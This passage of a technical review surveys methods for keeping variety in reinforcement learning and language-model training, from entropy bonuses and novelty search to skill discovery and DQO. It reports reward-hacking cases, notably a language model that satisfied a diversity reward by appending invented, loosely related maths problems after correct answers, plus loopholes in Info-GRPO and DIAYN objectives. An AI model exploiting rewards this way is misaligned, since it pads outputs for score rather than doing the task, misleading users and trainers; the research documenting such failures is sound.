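The selective method also penalises the squared difference between the current entropy and the entropy before training, which discourages the model from raising entropy above its starting level. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks was 46.1% with this method, 44.5% with the plain bonus and 44.2% with no bonus. The gain was larger when the model answered each question many times and only its most common answer counted. Accuracy was then 54.6% with the selective method, 49.2% with the plain bonus and 48.7% with no bonus.

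Choosing the most uncertain places assumes that the reasoning branches there. *Reasoning with Exploration* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) supports this, finding higher entropy at words such as "because" and "however" and in sentences where a model checks its work. But according to Wang and colleagues, less than 10% of high-entropy tokens belong to planning phrases. The two findings are compatible because planning phrases are rare, even though most of them are uncertain. Most uncertain tokens are only variations in wording or calculation, so a bonus on uncertain places still rewards many synonyms.

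If the model was uncertain when it wrote a token, Cheng and colleagues increase that token's credit in a good answer, or reduce its blame in a bad one, by up to half. No gradient flows through the entropy used to measure this uncertainty, so training does not directly reward uncertainty, and a successful choice at an uncertain point becomes more certain. Wang and colleagues make a similar adjustment only for planning phrases. With one of their models, this raised accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark from 77.6% to 80.2%, while a plain entropy bonus lowered it to 57.4% and made the answers much longer.

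Each method tends to do best in its own inventors' experiments, so it is hard to say which is best overall. Cui and colleagues proposed two methods that limit the updates responsible for most of the collapse. verl's *Recipe*, a documentation page from a training software library, reports average gains over GRPO of 2.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 points for a 32-billion-parameter model. But when Hu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the same two methods, both scored about 2 points below GRPO. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that developers have achieved strong results both with and without an entropy bonus.

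### Different seeds, different reasoning

Hu and colleagues propose Info-GRPO, a method for getting variety between whole answers while keeping each answer certain. The model writes 16 answers to each training question, eight from the plain question and eight from the question plus a short phrase containing a random seed, a number from 1 to 10. Each seed is meant to lead to its own line of reasoning. After training, people use the model without seeds.

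The idea comes from the mutual information between seeds and answers:

mutual information = entropy of answers − entropy of answers once the seed is known

Mutual information is the entropy of the answers minus their entropy once the seed is known. If a model makes 1,000 independent random choices between two equally likely synonyms, whatever the seed, both entropies are 693 nats and the mutual information is 0. If one of two equally likely seeds always leads to algebra and the other to geometry, with fixed wording, the first entropy is 0.69 nats and the second is 0, so the mutual information is 0.69. With ten seeds, mutual information cannot exceed ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, however long the answers are.

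The training objective differs from this formula in two ways. It gives the first term only half weight, and it calculates that term from the answers without a seed. These examples, with two seeds, show the difference:

| How the model answers | Mutual information | Info-GRPO's version |
|---|---|---|
| Seed decides between algebra and geometry | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Algebra only, 1,000 random synonyms | 0 | −347 |
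| Algebra only, seed decides between two fixed wordings | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Algebra only, random synonyms without a seed, fixed wording with one | 0 | 347 |

The first and third rows assume that without a seed the model uses both versions equally often. When the seed controls a change, neither formula distinguishes a change of strategy from a change of wording. The last row shows a loophole in Info-GRPO's formula, where a model could score very well by being random without a seed and predictable with one. In practice, Hu and colleagues use a weight of only 0.005 on the whole term, and entropy fell during their runs. When they gave the first term full weight, training became unstable and accuracy on AIME 2024 dropped to 52.5%, below ordinary GRPO.

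Four models were trained, and the results were averaged over five maths tests. The adaptive bonus in the table switches on when entropy gets too low.

| Starting model | GRPO | Adaptive bonus | Info-GRPO | Gain in pass@8 over GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.22% | 40.43% | 41.42% | 2.99 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.04% | 47.95% | 49.05% | 0.87 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.45% | 63.48% | 65.99% | 2.85 points |
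| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.73% | Not tested | 61.62% | 2.21 points |

Average accuracy improved by 3 to 4 points on three models but hardly at all on Qwen2.5-7B, which Hu and colleagues say is too weak to produce good alternatives. On AIME 2025, its answers after Info-GRPO were the most diverse of any method by embedding distance, but only 8.75% were correct, compared with 10.83% after GRPO. Yet it had the largest gain of the four models in pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight answers is right. This goes against Hu and colleagues' suggestion that more diversity can lower that chance. The added variety seems to have helped the model find correct answers without improving its typical answer.

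Info-GRPO also needed fewer answers per question to reach the same accuracy by majority vote. On AIME 2024, one model trained with Info-GRPO reached 80% with 8 answers per question, while the same model trained with GRPO needed 64. These figures are rough because each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 percentage points and each result comes from a single training run.

It is also unclear how much the seeds contribute. Adding them to ordinary GRPO without the new term lowered average accuracy from 45.0% to 42.2%, so they don't help on their own. The new term also pushes the model to be more certain, which might explain much of the gain. Hu and colleagues say that using the same seed on every question would separate the two effects, but they have not tried it.

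## Novelty, surprise and distinguishable skills

An entropy bonus makes an agent's single actions random, but random actions rarely add up to different behaviours. An agent that steps left or right at random 100 times has the highest possible entropy at every step, yet it usually ends within about 10 steps of its starting point. Designers who want variety in whole courses of action therefore reward something about where the actions lead. Three such rewards are common:

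| Reward for | What the designer measures |
|---|---|
| Novelty | How far a behaviour is from the most similar earlier ones |
| Surprise | How rarely the agent has met a situation, or how badly it predicted it |
| Distinguishable skills | How well a classifier can tell which skill the agent is using |

### Novelty search in a deceptive maze

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, copies the ones with the highest scores, makes small random changes to the copies and repeats. The score normally measures progress towards a goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, replaced it with

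novelty(x) = average distance from behaviour x to its k nearest neighbours

A behaviour's novelty is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours, which are drawn from the current population and an archive of past behaviours that were highly novel when they appeared. Suppose earlier robots stopped at positions 0, 1 and 2 along a corridor, and k is 2. A new robot that stops at 10 has a novelty of (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, while one that stops at 1.5 has a novelty of 0.5. The archive discourages the search from returning to behaviours it has already covered.

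Lehman and Stanley tested this on a simulated robot that had to navigate a maze. A small neural network controlled the robot, using sensors for the nearest walls and the direction of the goal. For novelty search, a robot's behaviour was the place where it ended up. The comparison method used the same algorithm but scored each robot by how close to the goal it ended up. A third version picked the parents of the next generation at random.

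| Maze | Novelty search | Closeness to the goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not tested |

The hard maze has dead ends close to the goal, and the real route first leads away from the goal. A robot that sets out along the real route scores worse than one stuck in a dead end, so the goal-based search discards it. Under novelty search, a robot that stops in a dead end scores poorly once several others have stopped there. Robots that stop anywhere new become parents, including those partway along the real route, and their descendants can then get further.

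Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is better in general. They designed the hard maze to mislead a search for the goal, so the result shows how badly a reasonable-looking score can fail. In the medium maze both methods always succeeded, though novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and the goal-based search needed about 56,000. Novelty search also does not reward refining a solution once it finds one, and someone still has to check each robot against the goal to know when to stop.

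Novelty search kept its advantage on a harder problem, teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk. Its controllers walked 4.0 metres on average in 15 seconds, compared with 2.9 metres for controllers selected for distance. Many of the distance-selected controllers lunged forward and never developed a repeating step.

### Which differences count

Novelty search depends on what the researcher chooses to compare. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, the success rate in the hard maze fell from 39 of 40 to 11 of 40. Robots at opposite ends of the maze can be equally far from the goal, and the search treats them as the same. Recording the end positions less precisely did much less harm. With the maze divided into 16 squares, the search took about three times as many trials but still found solutions, because distant places still counted as different.

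A description can also include too much. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) warns that excessive detail can send the search into behaviours unrelated to the task. Lehman and Stanley's robots avoided this problem, as the two had expected they might. Performance hardly changed when they recorded each robot's position at 200 moments, which gives 400 numbers per behaviour. They explain that their algorithm starts with very small neural networks and adds parts gradually, so it tries simple, regular behaviours before chaotic ones.

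Removing two walls from the maze hurt novelty search far more than adding hundreds of dimensions. The robots could now leave the maze, and each slightly different path into the empty space outside counted as novel, although it did not help them learn the maze. Novelty search solved this version in 5 of 100 runs, not significantly more than the 2 of 100 for goal-based search. The number of dimensions therefore seems to matter less than how many useless behaviours are easy to produce and also count as different under the chosen measure.

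The archive can still be too small for a high-dimensional behaviour space, such as the one in *BR-NS* (2021), where a four-legged robot's behaviour is described by 16 points along its path, or 32 numbers. The search can then go round in cycles, because behaviours that have dropped out of the archive look new again. Novelty search also does worse in more complicated mazes. In *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), it succeeded 48 times in the hard maze, 39 in a very hard one and 24 in an extremely hard one, even though the researchers had tuned k for each maze.

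### Keeping the best solution of each kind

MAP-Elites, the best-known method of what researchers call quality-diversity search, brings the goal back. The designer picks a few features of behaviour and divides their possible values into a grid. For walking robots the features might be step length and step height, with ten ranges each, so the grid has 100 cells. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

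1. Pick a robot at random from the filled cells.
2. Copy it with small random changes.
3. Test the copy, to find its cell and how far it walks.
4. Keep the copy if the cell is empty or if it walks further than the robot already there.

Robots compete only within a cell, so a poor walker with an unusual gait survives until a better one with the same gait replaces it. The designer therefore needs no weight λ to trade quality against diversity. But the trade-off returns when the grid is summarised in one number, often the total quality of all its robots. Fifty robots that each walk 1 metre then score 50, while ten that each walk 4 metres score 40.

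MAP-Elites also depends on hand-chosen features, and its grid grows quickly as features are added. Six features with ten ranges each give a million cells, most of which a search of ordinary length would never fill. When tests are noisy, a mediocre robot that walks unusually far once, by luck, can keep better robots out of its cell, which is the regressional form of Goodhart's law.

*Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) questions whether a search needs an explicit mechanism for diversity. The researchers divided a maze into regions and treated the reward an agent collected in each region as a separate objective. They then used lexicase selection, which chooses each parent by considering the objectives one at a time in random order and keeping only the best candidates on each. With 16 or 64 objectives, this did better than MAP-Elites. But the regions are still a description of behaviour chosen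 by a person, and an agent that is best in one region survives much as it would in its own cell of a MAP-Elites grid.

### Bonuses for surprise

Novelty search compares whole behaviours after they have finished. Reinforcement learning can instead give a bonus at every step, added to the task reward. The simplest bonus depends on how often the agent has been in a state:

bonus = 1/√n

where n is the number of visits so far. It is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. (Like other bonuses that depend on an agent's history, this one can change which policy is best.)

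Counting works when there are few states. An agent that sees the world through a camera almost never gets exactly the same image twice, so nearly every count would be 1. Some researchers estimate counts from how common similar images have been. Others use the error of a prediction:

bonus = ‖predicted embedding of the next image − actual embedding‖²

A neural network makes the prediction from the current image and the agent's action. Its errors are large in unfamiliar places and shrink as the agent gathers experience there, so the agent moves on. Researchers often call this a curiosity bonus.

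*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) trained agents on this bonus alone in 54 simulated environments. With one kind of embedding, the agents outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, although they were never rewarded for points. In Super Mario Bros., an agent reached 11 levels.

The researchers suggest that game designers put new sights where players make progress, so agents that seek out new sights also tend to score well. That makes the games a favourable test of curiosity. Even in these games, curiosity sometimes failed to raise the score. In Pong, the agents learned to keep the ball bouncing for as long as possible, and their scores levelled off. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies eventually lasted so long that the game's emulator broke down.

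### The noisy television

A prediction-error bonus can keep rewarding an agent for watching random events, a weakness known as the noisy-television problem. Suppose a television switches at random among 30 equally likely channels, and the bonus is −ln p, where p is the probability that the agent's model gave to what happened. Even with a perfect model, the agent receives ln 30, or about 3.4, at every switch. In a corridor where nothing is random, a perfect model would reduce the bonus to zero. With the squared-error bonus, a perfect model of the television still leaves an average bonus equal to the variance of the pictures' embeddings.

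An agent can also earn more reward from the television than from the task. With a weight of 0.01 on the bonus and a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that changes channels forever earns 0.034 per step, for a discounted total of 0.034/(1 − 0.99) = 3.4, which is more than a single reward of 1 for reaching a goal.

Burda and colleagues did not see this effect in their games, so they tested for it in a three-dimensional maze with nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It received a reward of 1 only at the goal. Agents trained on that reward alone did not reach the goal in any trial. With the curiosity bonus added, agents typically learned to reach it every time.

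The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though in long runs some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently. The published curves average only three runs each, which is enough to show a large delay but not to estimate how often agents eventually learn to reach the goal.

The slowdown affected both embeddings that Burda and colleagues tested, one from a network with random weights and one from a network that learned to infer the agent's action from the images before and after a step. The second embedding should leave out things the agent cannot affect, such as leaves moving in the wind, but the agent does affect this television because it decides when the channel changes. They write that an agent that is itself the source of randomness can reward itself without making progress.

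### Random network distillation

Later that year, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) changed what the agent has to predict. A target neural network with fixed random weights turns each image into an arbitrary vector, and a second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce that vector for the images the agent sees. The bonus is the predictor's squared error, which is small for images like those it has trained on and larger for unfamiliar ones.

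The researchers list four reasons for a prediction error:

- The predictor has seen too few similar examples.
- The thing it has to predict is random.
- The predictor lacks information, or is too simple for the task.
- Training has failed to find the best predictor.

Prediction error indicates novelty only when it comes from a shortage of similar training examples. Random network distillation avoids errors from randomness because the target network's output depends only on the image the agent receives. It also avoids errors from an overly simple predictor, because the predictor can be the same kind of network as the target. It does not remove errors caused by imperfect training.

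The researchers tested the idea by changing only what the predictor had to predict. They compared the results with ordinary training (PPO) and with average human scores on six Atari games that are hard to explore.

| Game | No bonus | Predicting the next image's features | Random network distillation | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
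| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent that predicted the next image ended up performing worse than an agent with no bonus. The researchers had set the game to repeat the agent's previous action at random, so an agent at the edge of a room could not know whether its next step would take it across. It went back and forth between two rooms and kept earning the bonus, as an agent can by watching the unpredictable images on a noisy television.

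Random network distillation helped a great deal in three games and made little difference in the others. One remaining limit is that the agent doesn't plan far ahead. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has six doors and four keys, and each key opens only one door. To open the last two doors, the agent has to leave two easier ones shut, but opening those earns points immediately, and the bonus for saving keys is too small to make up for the lost points.

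### Dancing with skulls

Once an agent trained with random network distillation had collected all the points it could get reliably, it often began interacting with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers called this "dancing with skulls" and saw similar behaviour in Pitfall!.

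They suggest that dangerous states are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience, so the predictor's error on them stays higher. If so, this differs from the noisy television problem because the agent correctly identifies states it has seldom seen. The fault lies in treating rare states as always worth pursuing, so filtering out randomness better would not stop the agent from seeking danger.

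The researchers' decision to count future bonuses past the end of a game may also have contributed. They did this because an agent that loses all future bonuses when it dies might become too cautious to explore. That makes sense in a simulator, where the agent can start a new game, but a physical robot with the same bonus could break itself.

### Which kinds of noise each bonus handles

Another remedy is to reward learning progress, or how much the agent's predictions improve. Random events stop producing progress once the model has learned their average, so the agent earns no further reward for watching them. Researchers proposed this in the early 1990s, but Burda and colleagues thought such methods required too much computation at scale. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) returns to the idea and describes robust exploration near noisy televisions as a problem that is still open.

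The results in the table below follow from how each bonus works. The Atari experiment also supports the results in the bottom row for prediction error and random network distillation, but no others.

| Source of noise | Count bonus | Error in predicting the next image | Random network distillation | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen that switches among 30 fixed pictures | Fades | Persists | Fades | Fades |
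| Static that never repeats exactly | Persists with exact counts | Persists | Fades if the predictor copes with new static | Fades |
| Step that may or may not cross a doorway | Fades | Persists | Fades | Fades |

Learning progress looks best here, but it rewards the agent for learning anything, useful or not. If a television plays a long film in a loop, the agent could keep earning the bonus for a long time by improving its predictions of the film, because nothing in it is random. None of these bonuses contains information about what the designer cares about.

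### Skills that a classifier can tell apart

A curiosity bonus produces one agent that keeps changing. Some designers want a fixed set of different behaviours, called skills, that they can use later for tasks they don't yet know. In *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018), a method known as DIAYN, the agent receives the number of a skill at the start of each episode and keeps it throughout. A classifier looks at the states the agent visits and guesses the number. The agent's reward is

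reward = ln q(skill | state) − ln p(skill)

where q is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct skill and p is how often that skill comes up. Agent and classifier therefore work towards the same end. Averaged over skills and states, the reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between them, the quantity that Info-GRPO applied to random seeds and answers.

DIAYN samples all skills with equal probability. An earlier method learned these probabilities during training and soon used only a handful of skills, because those that were already distinctive were sampled more often and so improved further. Routers in mixtures of experts can collapse onto a few experts in much the same way.

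With K equally likely skills, p is 1/K and the reward becomes ln K + ln q. Since q cannot exceed 1, the reward cannot exceed ln K. With ten skills:

| Classifier's probability for the correct skill | Reward |
|---|---|
| 10% (guessing) | 0 |
| 50% | 1.61 |
| 99% | 2.29 |
| 100% | 2.30 |

Suppose a robot's ten skills consist of standing still with one leg at ten slightly different angles. If the classifier assigns 99% probability to the correct skill each time, the reward is 2.29. Running in ten different directions could raise the reward by at most 0.01, and those skills are much harder to learn. Adding skills raises the maximum reward, to 4.6 for a hundred skills, but standing still with the leg at a hundred slightly different angles would reach that maximum too.

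Eysenbach and colleagues recognised that a slight difference can make skills distinguishable without making them meaningfully diverse. They therefore also rewarded each skill for acting as randomly as possible. To remain recognisable, a skill then has to stay far enough from the others that its random actions don't carry it into states that another skill visits. Their simulated robots learned to run, hop and flip, and one of the skills solved some standard tasks although the agent had never received the tasks' rewards.

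The extra randomness did not prevent the problem in later tests. In *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) trained DIAYN on the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, with each skill defined by two continuous numbers instead of chosen from a list. The robot learned to take up different postures while staying in place. On the Ant and another robot, the first and last states of an episode were closer together with DIAYN than with random actions.

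More training could even make the skills less useful. Park and colleagues used sets of eight DIAYN skills from different stages of training to get a running robot over hurdles, and the later sets did worse. Static postures are easier for a classifier to recognise than jumps, so training towards recognisable skills gradually removed the jumping. This is a clear case of Goodhart's law, because the skills became less useful even though the target still measured how recognisable they were.

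### Rewarding distance

Park and colleagues' own method, LSD, rewards a skill for how far it takes the robot. A network φ turns each state into a vector, and each skill z is a direction in the same space. Over an episode the reward adds up to

reward = (φ(last state) − φ(first state)) · z

Without a constraint, φ could make this reward arbitrarily large by stretching tiny differences between states. LSD therefore requires that the vectors of two states are never further apart than the states themselves. The robot can then raise its reward only by changing its state a lot, in a direction that matches its skill. On the Ant, this produced skills that moved the robot far from its starting point in almost every direction.

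Even this reward has a loophole if the skills are given the usual codes, which for four skills are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. Suppose the robot runs to the same distant point whatever its skill, and φ records the distance in the first position. The first skill then earns the full distance and the others earn nothing, so the average reward is a quarter of the distance even though all four skills do the same thing. Park and colleagues replaced the zeros with −1/3. The four codes then add up to zero, so behaviour shared by all the skills earns nothing on average.

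Measures based on distance depend on which distance they use. LSD uses the straight-line distance between states, so a radian of knee movement counts as much as a metre of travel unless someone rescales the numbers. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) proposes a learned distance that gives more weight to changes in things that are hard to control, such as the position of an object, and less to changes in things that are easy to control, such as the robot's own joint angles. Straight-line distance means very little for camera images, because a small change in the light can alter every pixel.

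*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) measures distance in time instead. The distance between two states is the smallest number of steps needed to get from one to the other, whatever the states look like. Two consecutive states can be at most 1 apart, so if z has length 1, an episode of 200 steps can earn a reward of up to 200. If any posture is only three steps from any other, changing posture can earn at most 3. METRA was the first method of its kind to find varied ways of moving for simulated four-legged and humanoid robots from images alone.

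Researchers disagree about why METRA works. *Can a MISL Fly?* (Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues, 2024) shows that METRA's training of φ closely approximates a standard method for raising mutual information, and that its reward for the agent equals a mutual-information term plus an exploration bonus. A simpler method based on this analysis did about as well as METRA on six control tasks. The paper also points out that METRA, as implemented, limits the distance between consecutive states only on average. On either account, plain mutual information lacks the part that makes the agent explore.

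The reward for distance also excludes some useful skills. It depends only on the first and last states, so a movement that returns to its starting pose earns nothing. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) first tried to build on METRA, but METRA's reward fell to zero for the repetitive motions the method had to teach, so it built on DIAYN instead.

### Different, but not wanted

Skills that cover a lot of distance can still be bad. Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, trained METRA on the Cheetah, a simulated running robot, using camera images. The robot flipped over in more than 70% of episodes. Rolling covers distance as well as running does, but it could damage a real robot.

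Their remedy multiplies the skill reward by a score for how desirable the resulting state is. If the robot's state is available as numbers, a language model such as ChatGPT or Claude writes the scoring function from a description of the task. For the Cheetah, the language model identified which number was the body's angle and wrote a function that gives a score of 0 to any angle beyond 90 degrees. If only images are available, a model that matches images to text compares each image with the phrases "agent stands normally" and "agent flips over". The robot then learned to run with very few flips while covering about as much ground.

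Both parts of the product were necessary. An agent trained on the desirability score alone rarely flipped, but it hardly moved. A robot trained with a rival method, which used a classifier trained on demonstrations of good and bad behaviour, still flipped in over 35% of episodes because the classifier had learned to judge by the colour of the ground. In a simpler test, where the robot only had to stay out of an area, a hand-written score did better than the one from the image model. These results come from only three training runs per method, and the score covers only harms that someone has thought to describe.

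*COLLIE* (2026) places such work in a wider shift from mutual information to distance and then to guidance, alongside other methods that steer skills by safety limits or human values. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) instead drops the separate phase in which an agent practises skills without a task. Its agent, Wayfarer, learns its skills while it learns the game, so its attempts to score points determine which experiences the skills come from. That should leave less room for useless variety, but the skills may suit only the task they were learned on.

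## Differences between a generative model's outputs

Anyone can check how varied a language model or an image generator is by giving it the same request several times and comparing the results. In an example from *Forty Shades of Blue*, the open language model Qwen3-8B named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times it was asked for a well-received book that often appears on top book lists. Such repetition hardly matters when a question has one right answer, but it is little help to someone who wants story ideas or to a system that makes many attempts at a hard problem.

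### How training narrows the answers

Developers usually finish a generative model by training it to earn higher rewards. The rewards come from a reward model that has learned people's preferences, or from an automatic check, such as comparing the final answer with the correct one. This training doesn't reward a model for keeping its second-best answers. If recommending one city earns 0.80 and recommending another earns 0.79, the model gets the highest average reward by always recommending the first.

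Many developers add a penalty on the KL divergence, which holds the model near its original behaviour. *GARDO* gives a formula for how often the best policy under such a penalty produces output A compared with output B:

P(A) / P(B) = original ratio × exp((reward of A − reward of B) / β)

Here β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the model originally produced A and B equally often, and A's reward is higher by 0.1. With β = 0.1, A becomes 2.7 times as likely as B. With β = 0.01, A becomes about 22,000 times as likely. If the rewards are equal, the ratio stays at its original value, so the penalty can only preserve variety the model already had.

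Reinforcement learning can greatly reduce the variety of a model's answers. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave an average of 5.28 different answers to an open-ended prompt before ordinary reinforcement learning and 2.08 after it. For a related model with 70 billion parameters, the average fell from 2.95 to 2.31. Both models had already been trained as assistants, so they had probably lost some variety before this training began.

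Narrowing can also make a model lose correct solutions. On OlympiadBench, a set of 675 competition problems, ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B-Base's single-attempt accuracy from 41.3% to 51.8%. But the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 128 attempts fell from 73.8% to 71.6%, because the trained model had lost some solutions that the original found occasionally. The loss is small, and on three other competitions, with 30 problems each, the trained model was still ahead at 128 attempts.

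### Counting only the good answers

Researchers disagree about how much of this loss matters. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that bad answers should not count towards diversity. They measure effective semantic diversity, the diversity among answers that meet a quality threshold. When the answers are programs, they treat two as the same if both programs give the same output on every test input.

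Suppose a model writes ten different programs, of which three work. After training, nine of its ten programs work, but those nine fall into only five kinds. Its raw diversity, which counts all distinct programs, has dropped from ten to at most six, while its effective diversity, which counts only distinct programs that work, has risen from three to five.

Shypula and colleagues found that models trained on preferences varied less in wording and sentence structure than models without that training. The preference-trained models had more effective semantic diversity, but because they produced more good answers, not because their good answers differed more from one another.

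This doesn't contradict the fall from 5.28 to 2.08, because the result depends on how often the original model fails. Many generated programs don't run, so an improvement in quality can easily outweigh a loss of variety. When someone asks for a shade of blue, almost every answer is acceptable, so training removes variety but can add little quality. The result also depends on the number of attempts. On the olympiad problems, the trained model led with 32 attempts, but the original led with 64.

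### Rewarding the volume of a group of answers

Chen and colleagues' method, DQO, tries to prevent the narrowing with the determinant. (This is the method behind the city recommendations.) For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, usually four, and an embedding model turns each into a vector of length 1. Training then maximises

sum of the answers' rewards + λ ln det(L) − β × KL divergence

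where L is the matrix of similarities between the answers and λ is the weight on diversity.

Chen and colleagues show that when λ equals β, the first two terms combine into a single volume. Each answer's vector keeps its direction but becomes longer if its reward is higher. The probability that the best policy produces a given group of answers is then proportional to the squared volume of the box that their vectors span, so the policy favors groups whose answers are both good and different.

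The derivation assumes a model that chooses all the answers in a group together. A real language model writes each answer without access to the others, so it can only spread its probability more widely. Even if it chose evenly among four cities, four answers would name four different cities only 9% of the time.

In practice, DQO uses the more stable ln det(L + I), and credits each answer with how much this value would fall if that answer were removed. Suppose three of four answers are identical and the fourth is at right angles to them. The fourth gets 0.69 and each of the identical answers gets 0.29. If answers were not credited individually, all four would get the same credit, and training would have a noisier signal about which answer added the variety.

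The results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, were encouraging but not uniquely so:

| Training | Correct with one attempt | Correct at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 76.8% | 87.9% |
| With an entropy term | 77.0% | 92.6% |
| DQO, λ = 1 | 76.3% | 91.2% |
| DQO, λ = 5 | 77.7% | 93.3% |

Training in these runs used a reward model, so checking whether the answers are correct is a separate test. DQO clearly helped when the model had ten attempts, but at its usual weight the entropy method did slightly better. On Dolly, a set of everyday instructions, the entropy method lowered the quality score from 5.65 to 4.71, while DQO raised it to 5.92. The Dolly scores are weaker evidence because they come from the reward model used in training.

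People also compared DQO's answers with the reward-only model's on 18 prompts. They rated DQO's as more diverse on 17 prompts and equally diverse on the other.

### A correct answer followed by another problem

Chen and colleagues at first trained a model on GSM8K with a simpler reward that checked only the final answer. The model earned both the correctness and diversity rewards by solving the problem and then adding random or irrelevant text.

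One problem asked how many coins a girl had in total. The model correctly answered 110. It then wrote an unrelated multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5 and began to solve it. The check ignored everything after the answer, but the embedding represented the whole response. The extra text could therefore make the four responses look different even if they all solved the original problem in the same way. A correctness gate like DIVER's would not have helped, because these answers were correct.

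Chen and colleagues then tried to require relevance by multiplying the diversity term by the cosine similarity between the prompt and the response. The model learned to add text that was only superficially related to the prompt. For example, after correctly calculating that Bobby's lunches and breaks add up to 5 hours, it made up a problem about how long Bobby has to walk his dog and answered that too. The embedding model probably scored the added problem as relevant because it used the name Bobby and the style of a school maths problem.

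The exploitation disappeared when a reward model scored the whole response instead of just the final answer. Chen and colleagues conclude that rewarding only outcomes is inherently open to this kind of exploitation once training adds another objective. However, a reward model can misjudge answers and may have weaknesses of its own, while checking the final answer takes little compute and is nearly error-free. They list this as a limit on where DQO can be used.

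### When variety outweighs quality

DQO can also fail without any trick. Chen and colleagues varied how much of the identity matrix I they added to L, from the full matrix down to a tenth of it. The amount added changes how strongly training rewards an unusual answer. For the example with three identical answers and one different one, the third column below, calculated with their formula, shows how much more diversity credit the different answer gets, multiplied by λ.

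| λ | Share of I added | Extra credit for the different answer | Distinct four-word sequences | Quality of one answer | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.41 | 69% | 6.56 | 8.74 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.76 | 83% | 6.72 | 8.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 84% | 6.04 | 8.75 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.01 | 96% | 3.44 | 6.38 |

With λ = 1 and a tenth of the identity matrix, variety rose sharply while quality on Dolly fell from 6.56 to 3.44. (Other tables in the paper give 5.92 for the default setting, but the fall is large from either starting point.) During training, the researchers scaled the quality reward to a maximum of about 1. In the last row, the reward for being different could therefore be about twice the reward for the best possible answer.

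The extra variety didn't help someone who could pick from several answers either, since the best of ten answers also got worse. On GSM8K, the same change at λ = 1 lowered accuracy with one attempt from 76.3% to 73.3% but raised accuracy with ten attempts from 91.2% to 93.9%. At λ = 2, both accuracies fell.

Quality was about the same or slightly better until the extra credit reached 0.76, but it had collapsed at 2.01. A designer who tested only the settings in the first two rows might conclude that more diversity was harmless.

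### Rewarding different meanings

DARLING, the method in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, replaces embedding distance with a classifier that predicts whether two answers mean the same thing. The classifier was trained on human labels and matched them on 78% of new examples. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers in its group that differ from it. During training, DARLING multiplies this share by the quality reward.

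The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 prompts from real conversations. The win rate in the table is how often GPT-4o judged the model's answers better than those of a fixed baseline, adjusted for answer length.

| Training | Win rate | Different answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| The same, without dividing by the standard deviation | 52.6% | 2.28 |
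| Quality × rare word sequences | 53.8% | 3.59 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |

DARLING kept the original variety and had the highest win rate. But it leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and that change alone accounts for more than half of its lead over ordinary reinforcement learning. On a separate set of hard prompts, DARLING won 31.1% of comparisons and ordinary reinforcement learning won 33.9%, a difference within the margin of error.

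The count of different answers comes from NoveltyBench, whose classifier was trained on the same human labels as DARLING's, so the count is also not an independent check.

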